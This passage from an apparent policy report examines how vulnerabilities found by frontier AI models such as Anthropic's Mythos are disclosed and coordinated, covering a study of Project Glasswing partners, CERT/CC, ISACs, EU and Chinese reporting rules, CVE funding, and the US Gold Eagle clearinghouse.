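Glasswing may not have caused the whole increase. Epoch notes that more people may have looked for flaws after the announcement. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that CVE publication began to speed up in October 2022, and that the total depends on the habits of hundreds of organizations that issue entries. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total by early November, though that count excludes many flaws that partners found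 with Mythos and published under their own names.

### Companies with access and companies without it

A comparison with companies that never got the model can remove some of these other influences. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied 13 organizations that did get it, made up of Glasswing's twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them mainly with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. Adding nine Russian firms as a check barely changed the result, but those firms had published only ten flaws in the period.

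The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth in the two groups. For example, if companies with access tripled the number of flaws they published while companies without it published 1.5 times as many as before, the general trend would account for growth of 1.5 times and access for the remaining doubling. Mosk applied this method to monthly counts from October 2025 to September 2026, using logarithms to compare percentage growth. The model also adjusted for each company's usual level and for changes that affected all companies in a given month.

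The result is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before partners got access, and no effect in a test that set the launch date a year earlier. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from Mosk's standard errors.

| Outcome for treated firms | Compared with | Estimated change | Range |
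|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | Chinese firms | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Flaws published, to May only | 26 large non-Chinese firms | +40% | −5% to +107% |
| High-impact flaws published | Chinese firms | +151% | +66% to +278% |
| Vendor's time to fix a reported flaw | Other non-Chinese vendors | −28% | −54% to +13% |
| Share of flaws attacked within one month | Chinese firms | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −1.8 to −0.1 |
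| Share of flaws attacked within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | −1.2 points, from 1.9% | −2.2 to −0.2 |
| Number of flaws attacked within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | −34% | −68% to +38% |

The first estimate amounts to about 36 additional published flaws per firm each month. The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow with only 13 treated firms, but a more cautious test still gives an increase of between 40 and 242 percent. The additional flaws were not mainly trivial ones or the memory errors that AI finds most easily. They also do not appear to be old reports released together, because the increase came from flaws published within three months of receiving a catalog number.

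The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws per firm each month before getting access to Mythos through Glasswing and 32 afterwards, which is the clearest sign that the firms were discovering more. But finds explicitly identified as internal account for only about a third of the overall increase. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, mostly from people who had no credited finds in 2024 and did not get Mythos through Glasswing.

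Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they might have stepped up their security work anyway. The comparison with 26 other large firms, such as Oracle and Adobe, addresses this problem better than the comparison with Chinese firms does, and its estimate is much smaller and could be zero. But it covers only the first two months, when the estimated effect relative to Chinese firms was also smaller. Cloudflare, one of the 26, was also already using Mythos by May, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

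Chinese firms could not use other American models either, so part of the difference in the Chinese comparison may come from tools that anyone outside China could buy. Anthropic released one such public model, Opus 4.6, in February. When Mosk separated out the period since then, the effect of Mythos fell to about 63 percent. That figure may be too low, because partners were already using Mythos in March and the calculation attributes that month's effect to Opus.

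China also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. These rules would not bias the result if they stayed the same, and Mosk found that Chinese disclosures rose after the launch. But flaws that the Chinese authorities withheld would not appear in any public record. VulDB, which catalogs many flaws in Chinese products, issued far fewer entries for those products from May to July, which may have exaggerated the effect in those months.

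Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. For flaws the Zero Day Initiative had reported, the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. These measurements leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed or disclosed, and there may be many. Glasswing partners told Anthropic they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, whereas Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organizations. Mosk also could not see whether customers installed the fixes, so the study does not show that hospitals or waterworks became safer.

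### Independent researchers and attackers

Independent researchers who searched the partners' products for flaws now had to compete with security teams that used Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had received credit for finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code, with a range of 7 to 80 percent, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other vendors' code rather than quit.

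This could protect companies outside the program, because skilled people are now searching their products. But the numbers are small. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, the drop is about one flaw every two years. Some of that drop may continue a decline that began in 2025. Mosk counted credited flaws, not income, so a researcher who finds as many flaws as before may still earn less.

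The share of flaws that attackers used fell largely because the treated firms published many more flaws, while the number under attack did not change detectably. Mosk concludes in the abstract that AI helped defenders fix flaws before attackers exploited them. In the discussion, Mosk says more carefully that attackers were not using the added flaws, which does not prove that they would have used them later.

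VulnCheck similarly reports that attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number would be just as low if the vulnerabilities were patched early, and it may take years of data to tell these explanations apart.

### What access alone would have achieved

Glasswing's partners received a powerful model, Mythos, along with free credits, a head start and a way to compare methods. Mosk's estimates measure the combined effect of these benefits. No comparable group of companies got Mythos without the program, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the coordination.

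Some evidence suggests that the model itself mattered. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details. Mosk cites a US government evaluation in which Mythos scored 57.2 on a test of writing attacks, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That result supports Anthropic on writing attacks but does not show which model is better at finding flaws.

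The large software companies would probably have found most of the same flaws in their own products if Anthropic had simply sold them Mythos. They own the code, employ security teams and could have paid for the model. Claude Security's customers repaired their own code quickly even with a weaker public model.

Open-source projects would probably have gained much less without Anthropic's program, because few volunteers could have paid for Mythos or hired firms to check its results. By November, the program had sent these projects 1,862 reports that outside experts had reviewed, which are the clearest product of its coordination. Coordination mattered less for the 3,225 unreviewed reports, since a buyer with a good scanner could have sent many of them.

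The effects on researchers and attackers would have depended on who else could buy the model. Independent researchers with Mythos would have had less reason to leave the partners' code. An unrestricted sale would also have given attackers the model, and Mosk's findings on exploitation come from a period when they did not have it. Selling only to vetted companies could have preserved the defenders' head start without any joint program, so the head start came from restricting access rather than from cooperation among the partners. Neither Anthropic's figures nor Mosk's include a count of the flaws that one partner fixed because another had warned it.

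## CERTs and ISACs as coordinators

Response teams, known as CERTs or CSIRTs, take reports of flaws and attacks and help affected organizations respond. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a membership organization through which one industry shares threat information. Both made the five decisions long before the frontier companies did. They have a recognized standing that Anthropic and OpenAI lack, but they find few flaws themselves, and some have depended on unreliable public funding.

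### Where response teams get their standing

In November 1988 a self-copying program written by graduate student Robert Tappan Morris spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The next month DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team with a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. DARPA (1988) argued that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to deal with such threats. The center's job was to connect experts, affected users and the authorities.

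This center, now called CERT/CC, had no statutory power over software makers. Its standing came from its government sponsor and from the vendors and researchers who chose to work with it. Anthropic's program began in much the same way, but unlike CERT/CC, Anthropic appointed itself as coordinator.

DARPA called CERT/CC a prototype for other teams. Universities, companies and governments in many countries then formed their own, and in 1990 some of these teams founded FIRST, their international association. Many national teams are now part of a government agency. CERT/CC is still at Carnegie Mellon, and CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, sponsors its work on vulnerability disclosure.

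### How CERT/CC handles a flaw in many products

Suppose the three volunteers who maintain the image library don't answer the person who found its flaw. The finder can report it to CERT/CC through VINCE, a website where finders, vendors and CERT/CC's analysts work on a case together. CERT/CC promises a response within three days. It would have reason to take this case because the maintainers have been silent for about two weeks, the flaw affects many vendors, and an attack could do national damage. But it can decline a valid report if the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.

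CERT/CC would then invite the phone maker, the hospital's supplier and the control-panel manufacturer. Analysts used to relay messages between vendors in such cases, but in VINCE everyone joins one discussion. Vendors need an account to see it, and those that join late can read all the earlier posts. This saves time, but every new invitation shows the whole discussion to another organization.

When a patch is ready, CERT/CC and the vendor try to get it to downstream vendors privately before the flaw becomes public. A week or two before publication, CERT/CC usually shows the vendors and the finder a draft advisory. Vendors can also publish their own statements with the advisory, even if they dispute CERT/CC's assessment.

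CERT/CC makes the final decisions about its own coordination and advisory, but whoever found the vulnerability owns the information about it and may publish it at any time. Vendors can also choose not to tell the public teams about a flaw. In 2018 Intel told Congress that it had not warned US-CERT, then the federal response team, about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre before news of them leaked.

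Anthropic's 15-day limit for unanswered reports is close to CERT/CC's threshold, so CERT/CC may receive cases that overloaded volunteers have not answered. It could also receive cases from Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. Gold Eagle discloses these flaws through CERT/CC's VINCE platform, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

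### Legal duties in Europe and China

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) gives public teams a firmer legal basis by making one team in each member state the coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. However, under Article 12, as reproduced by RGPD, the coordinator steps in at the request of the finder or the maker and has no general power to take over a case that both prefer to handle themselves.

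Countries have implemented the directive at different speeds. ENISA's *CVD Policy* describes a German portal that accepts anonymous reports. Greece has named its coordinator by law but is still drafting the detailed rules.

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a stronger duty on manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU. They must report any flaw in those products that attackers are actively using, as well as severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance gives them 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

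A manufacturer files once, normally with the response team in the country of its main EU establishment. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, though it can delay this for security reasons in exceptional circumstances. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The teams also give some of the information to the authorities that enforce the act, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer that warns others may therefore also draw a regulator's attention to its product.

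The reporting platform is still basic. Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that manufacturers have to enter each notification in a web form because the platform has no automated connection. It doesn't yet take voluntary reports. The reporting duty won't apply to organizations that support open-source software until December 2027.

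The act also doesn't cover most of the software flaws that the frontier companies know about. It requires only a product's maker to report a flaw, and only once attackers have used it. Anthropic can therefore keep a list of unexploited flaws in other people's software without reporting it under this rule.

China's rule covers more flaws because its two-day deadline for reporting to the industry ministry applies whether or not a flaw has been used in an attack. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued the rule together, and it took effect in September 2021 (Duan and Xie, 2021). According to the law firm Garrigues, vendors that fail to report or repair a flaw risk fines of up to 500,000 yuan, and platforms need government approval to publish flaws during important events.

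In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, and reported it first to the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

The Chinese state therefore learns of many flaws before anyone has fixed them. According to B2B Cyber Security, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned that state hackers could use these reports, and its analysts suspected that the hackers were already getting zero-days from the ministry's database. Outsiders cannot see what the ministry does with each report, so this remains an inference. But the possibility gives foreign vendors a reason to distrust the ministry as a coordinator, even though its legal mandate is undisputed.

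### ISACs and their members

ISACs began with a directive that President Bill Clinton signed in May 1998. It encouraged industry to create a center for sharing information about threats and flaws, suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model, and left the design to the private sector. Industries formed separate centers instead of a single one.

Members of an ISAC mostly exchange warnings about attacks, such as the address of a server that criminals are using or the wording of a fraudulent email. Many centers use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. A red warning is only for the people in the exchange. Recipients can share an amber warning with those who need it in their own organization and among its clients, a green warning with the wider community, and a clear warning with anyone. The organization that sends a warning chooses its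 label, which gives it some control over who learns of its security problems.

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, is a nonprofit that belongs to its members. Banks, insurers and other financial firms pay dues that rise with their size, and they elect the board. A bank can report an attack anonymously, which matters because its competitors are also members. FS-ISAC cannot punish a bank for weak security.

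The electricity center, E-ISAC, is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces security standards for the grid. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations of those standards. A utility that reports a break-in to E-ISAC might reveal a violation of its own, so NERC's rules forbid the center's staff to pass such information to their colleagues in enforcement. Utilities have to trust that staff follow this rule. Being part of NERC also gives E-ISAC a steady income, because NERC charges the center's costs to the power industry whether or not a particular utility shares anything.

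Members of either center can read others' warnings without contributing any. Reporting an attack takes staff time and risks embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* and concluded that, without suitable incentives, each firm would try to free ride on the others' security spending. Membership dues do not fix this, because a member pays the same whether or not it shares.

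Automatic collection works better where members accept it. In a program that E-ISAC manages with the US energy department, utilities install sensors that send network traffic data for analysis, so nobody has to decide after an attack whether to report it. The frontier companies have a similar advantage, since they could learn from the data they normally retain even if approved users never wrote a report.

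### How well they work

The best evidence for CERT/CC comes from software flaws of the early 2000s. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a flaw made the vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed, though part of the difference may be because CERT/CC picked flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

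Public teams now face many more reports. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, up from a year earlier. Even a tenth of Anthropic's 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers would more than double that load if they arrived at once.

Attackers also leave these teams less time. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate that attackers begin exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. CERT-EU, which serves the EU's institutions, concludes that AI has broken the traditional patch cycle. The average is probably a poor guide to the many flaws that nobody ever attacks. A 45-day timetable doesn't help with the flaws that attackers do use, so CERT/CC publishes sooner when it has evidence of exploitation.

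Some people who find flaws don't know these coordinators exist. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware of CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were. CERT/CC accepts vulnerability reports about any AI system and is one of only three channels, out of the 12 they surveyed, that allow anonymous reports. But its form has 13 required fields, while Anthropic's has five.

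There is much less evidence on ISACs. They can count alerts and members, but it is hard to count the attacks a warning prevented. The US Government Accountability Office (2023) audited how federal agencies share threat information with critical infrastructure, partly through ISACs, and found that the plan for the national cybersecurity strategy had no measures of whether the sharing achieved results. Members pay dues, which suggests they value the service, though a bank may also join because its regulators expect it to.

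### When public money runs short

All the organizations described so far rely on the CVE catalog, which gives each published flaw a number so that people can tell they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalog under contract with CISA. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). By then, some of the catalog's board members had announced a new foundation to take it over, because they thought a resource used worldwide should not depend on a single government.

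CISA denied that money had been the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* blamed a contract administration issue and noted that service had never stopped. Under either explanation, a problem with one agency's contract could have halted the CVE catalog.

Some of the catalog's overseers still cannot examine that arrangement. At a January 2026 meeting, a member of the CVE Board (2026) asked again to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the board's secretariat again could not provide it. Members were told at the same meeting that there would be no funding cliff in March, but despite public sponsorship, the board did not have the contract it would need to check this for itself.

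In June, supporters of the program planned to write CISA's role in it into law through the annual defense bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month, the House Rules Committee cleared the amendment for debate, according to the security company runZero (2026). A law could make the catalog harder to abandon, but CISA officials warned in August that rigid rules could stop it from adapting.

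*CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 new CVE entries for the year. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response, said in August that the CVE program was financially sound and would find a way to scale. Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, did not think it could keep up. The program has kept publishing, so the more immediate doubt is about the quality of its records. CISA released a plan to improve them in September, but experts quickly noted that CISA had not published the baseline figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Cerkovnik's departure became public a month later.

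The Multi-State ISAC gave free warnings and monitoring to state and local governments, including school districts and public utilities, largely at federal expense. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from that center and a related center for election offices. CISA ended the remaining agreement on September 30, 2025, and the nonprofit that runs the Multi-State ISAC began charging for membership. A small town with no security staff now has to pay for membership or go without these services. OpenAI invited state and local governments, among others, to apply for subsidized access a year later.

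### The five decisions, compared

| Decision | CERT/CC | EU national teams | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Any finder; affected vendors and trusted experts | Any finder or maker that asks for help | Financial firms that pay dues | Grid owners and operators, and selected partners |
| What is examined | Flaws that others report | Flaws that others report, including compulsory reports of exploited ones | Threats to finance | Threats to the grid |
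| Who holds the findings | CERT/CC and those in the case; the finder keeps ownership | National teams and, for compulsory reports, ENISA | Members, within the sender's limits | E-ISAC and its members, behind a barrier from enforcement staff |
| Who is told and when | CERT/CC decides, usually within 45 days | The team negotiates; the law sets deadlines for exploited flaws | The sender's label decides | The sender's label and E-ISAC's rules decide |
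| Who can be cut off | Parties that CERT/CC no longer trusts | Nobody can opt out of compulsory reporting | Members that break the rules or stop paying | Users that misuse information, though NERC's standards still bind them |

None of the four can run a powerful model on code across hundreds of organizations. They mostly wait for someone else to find a flaw or suffer an attack, so they have less influence than Anthropic over what people examine. They also cannot match the companies' spending. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is in credit for its own models, but it is still a hundred times the yearly sum that CISA first cut from the two centers.

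CERTs and ISACs have stronger claims to the other decisions. CERT/CC does not sell a model, so it gains no customers by admitting one vendor before another. Its neutrality has limits, because it may show unpublished flaws to its sponsors, including the US government. Banks that dislike how FS-ISAC shares information can vote for a different board, while Anthropic's published rules give program members no vote on whom it admits. If an EU team handles a disclosure badly, elected legislators can change the law it applies.

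The CVE program has begun to bring the companies into this older system. By August 2026 it had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign catalog numbers to flaws that their models find in certain software, under rules the two companies did not write. More than 530 organizations have this authority, many of them for their own products.

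## Government-led partnerships with industry

Governments have also tried to organize companies directly, so that they plan defenses, share warnings and repair flaws together. The power of such a public-private partnership depends on who convenes it, who decides and who may refuse. In the image-library example, a government agency could call the phone maker, the bank and the hospital's supplier to a meeting, but the phone maker would still decide when to ship its update, and the bank could stay away. If every member may refuse, the partnership lasts only as long as its members trust it and find it useful.

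### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021, after Congress told it to set up an office for joint cyber planning. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all of which later joined Project Glasswing. They planned for future threats with CISA, other agencies and foreign governments, and exchanged information about current attacks. When Log4Shell became public that December, members posted observations in a shared chat channel while CISA published a list of affected products. CISA set the agenda, but each company chose what to share and could leave at any time.

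Politico reported in 2024 that some outside experts had stopped contributing to the JCDC, partly because they thought CISA managed it poorly. Later that year CISA's advisory committee, which had many members from industry, recommended that the JCDC focus more narrowly on operational work and set clearer criteria for joining. It is also hard to show that the JCDC prevented attacks. The Government Accountability Office's complaint that nobody had planned to measure the results of threat sharing applies to the JCDC as much as to the ISACs.

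The JCDC then lost most of its support staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's contract with the technology firm ICF expired in July 2025 before the Department of Homeland Security had renewed it. One of the publication's sources said the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10.

CISA was also shrinking. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer and was not among the agencies that first received Mythos. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to contact at CISA to share threat intelligence. The agency has since planned to hire more than 300 people, but they will need time to rebuild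 those contacts.

In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, also abolished the legal framework for many of these conversations, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law normally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public. CIPAC gave companies an exemption, so that a pipeline operator, for example, could describe its weaknesses to officials in private. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until the legal protections returned, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026).

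Some contact continued, and Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported that a regular call among infrastructure industries went ahead days later. But the replacement council system, ANCHOR-CI, took more than a year to arrive. CyberScoop reported that CISA would run it and appoint members from industry, trade associations, and state and local governments. The depleted agency therefore has to run the new councils while persuading companies that had learned to manage without the old one to return.

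### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company that warns others about an attack may worry that a customer will sue it, a regulator will punish it, or a court will treat its talks with competitors as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities as well as signs of an attack.

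The law does not require anyone to share threat information, but it protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It exempts such sharing between companies from antitrust law. It also exempts what companies give the government from disclosure under public-records requests and limits regulators' use of it against them.

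Congress let the cyber threat-sharing law lapse at the end of September 2025 and has since revived it only for short periods, through temporary funding bills. The law is now due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035.

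Both parties broadly support a long extension of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it and wants to add a ban on government pressure to restrict speech on social media. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed sharing much, though it may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

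Legal protection has not been enough to make companies share threat data with the government. Under the 2015 Act, CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes this data between computers without anyone writing a report. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites federal audits showing that participation fell by 65 percent from its peak in 2020. By 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained, and one private platform supplied 89 percent of the data in the public collection. Many recipients ignored the warnings because they were not detailed enough to act on safely.

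The Internet Governance Project concludes that the law failed and that companies never needed its protection, since the antitrust authorities have long considered proper threat sharing legal. The audits support only part of this argument. The decline began years before the law lapsed, so a lack of legal protection cannot explain it. But the audits measured one government system, not the private exchanges that the law also covers. And an official antitrust policy gives companies less certainty than a law does, because the authorities can change the policy and private parties can still sue.

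### How Gold Eagle works

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a central point that collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and passes them to those who can fix the flaws. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the White House's national cyber director and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US military networks and spies on foreign ones.

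The Treasury was an unusual choice because its previous cybersecurity work mainly concerned banks. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in government, points to the role of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos and reportedly pushed for faster action. The arrangement gave CISA a supporting role in work it used to lead.

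The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14. If the bank's security team used an AI model to find the flaw in the image library, the team could report it through VINCE, CERT/CC's existing platform. Software would check whether the report described a real flaw, merge it with any report of the same flaw from the phone maker, and estimate its urgency. CERT/CC would then decide whether to take the case and coordinate disclosure with the three volunteers.

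Gold Eagle is also supposed to reduce duplicate searching. If one agency is already scanning the image library, another can scan something else. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said the search would use commercial models, including Mythos, and that government and industry engineers would work together on repairs. At launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to report flaws to the right people without leaks.

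Nobody has to submit a report or install a patch, and companies will hesitate to contribute if they don't know how the government will protect the information they send. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises them to check whether the 2015 Act covers their participation and to seek contractual protection if it doesn't. The official on the launch call said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired.

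The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that the launch announcement did not explain who would take part, how Gold Eagle would choose software to test, or how long members could keep findings among themselves. A water utility outside the program could not tell whether it would learn of a flaw on the same day as members or weeks later.

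### Results so far and experts' doubts

The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. It appears to have no public equivalent of Anthropic's dashboard.

In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, urged the government to record how quickly organizations were fixing flaws before the program started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it helped. She also doubted that the program could prevent much duplicate work, since researchers outside it would keep scanning whatever they chose. No central ranking of flaws can suit every organization, because a hospital and a bank may need to fix the same two flaws in a different order.

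Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the need for a clearinghouse to validate reports was "probably a bit outdated", because companies had become better at telling real flaws from false ones. The curl team's experience suggests otherwise, since a clearinghouse that caught the false alarms from Anthropic's scanner could have spared the team much of the checking.

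However, Gold Eagle might not have the staff for this. Moussouris said that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a program of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Gold Eagle was meant to reduce the backlog of reports, but will add to it if it collects them faster than CERT/CC can process them.

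That queue would also attract attackers, because someone who broke into the database could steal details of unpatched flaws in many products at once instead of attacking each maker separately. Frontier companies that hold details of unreported flaws pose a similar risk, and they would still be targets after sending copies to Gold Eagle.

Some experts question whether the government needs a new body. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said Congress had already given the job to CISA, which the government should rebuild. Private groups had also started efforts that summer. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, which may affect their view of a government competitor, though Lorenc said he hoped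 to cooperate with it.

The experts were more hopeful about getting patches installed. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are studying, and could tell the waterworks manufacturer which flaw to fix first. It could also advise a waterworks that cannot install a patch yet on how to protect itself. Anthropic cannot easily match this knowledge, because it sees misuse of its own models but has no spies or police.

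### When an intelligence agency wants to keep a flaw

The NSA can use unrepaired flaws to spy. If it learned of the flaw in the image library, it could send a booby-trapped picture to a foreign ministry and read the ministry's files. Telling the volunteers about the flaw would protect the waterworks but eventually end that operation.

In 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a tool the NSA had used for years to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Others built it into WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, but many organizations had not installed it.

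The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A board from ten departments and agencies then weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work. The board votes if it cannot agree, and an agency that loses can appeal within the White House. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. It reviews undisclosed flaws at least once a year.

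Outsiders can check little of this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government released 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had considered in earlier years and initially kept secret. The Office did not disclose how many flaws the government was still keeping secret.

The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for timely disclosure, so a bank's report to Gold Eagle would probably not go before the board. But the executive order also directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws, and a flaw found in a government scan seems much closer to the kind the process covers. The order does not mention the process, and it does not bar the NSA, which helps run Gold Eagle, from using what it learns there.

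The 2015 Act offers some protection by limiting how agencies may use information that companies share under it. The permitted uses are mainly defending computer systems and dealing with threats to life and certain crimes, and they do not include foreign espionage. If the law expires, companies that send new reports will lose this assurance and their protection from lawsuits.

No public evidence shows that the NSA has kept secret a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. The possibility may still deter foreign software makers, who distrust China's reporting rule for the same reason. Keeping flaws secret has also become riskier as others rediscover them more often.

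### The October task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, including its dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the task force, which answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. A few days earlier, Trump said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves.

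*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that CISA, which works mainly with operators of critical infrastructure, has no announced place on the task force. CISA may still contribute through Homeland Security or Gold Eagle. But a utility that spent years building a relationship with CISA now has to deal with the Treasury on flaws and an intelligence chief on AI. Clayton's leadership also does not ease the worry about how intelligence agencies might use reported flaws.

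CISA had hoped to prevent such fragmentation. While the agency was still working on a replacement for CIPAC, its official Nick Andersen told an audience that the government was planning an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group".

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), founded in 2016, combines several roles that the United States has divided among different organizations. It advises companies, responds to serious attacks and receives vulnerability reports. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

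Companies lend staff to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through a scheme called Industry 100, usually part-time, and keep paying them. An engineer from a phone maker might spend a day a week beside government analysts who can show her secret information about an attack. Companies choose whether to send anyone, and the NCSC chooses whom to accept and what they work on. This builds closer relationships than a web form can, but it favors large companies that can spare skilled staff.

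Britain also has GCHQ decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret, an arrangement in which an American would expect a conflict of interest. GCHQ discloses by default, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that settles disputed cases. An independent commissioner, who is required to have served as a senior judge, reviews the process. The American board includes more departments that might argue for disclosure, but it has no comparable outside reviewer.

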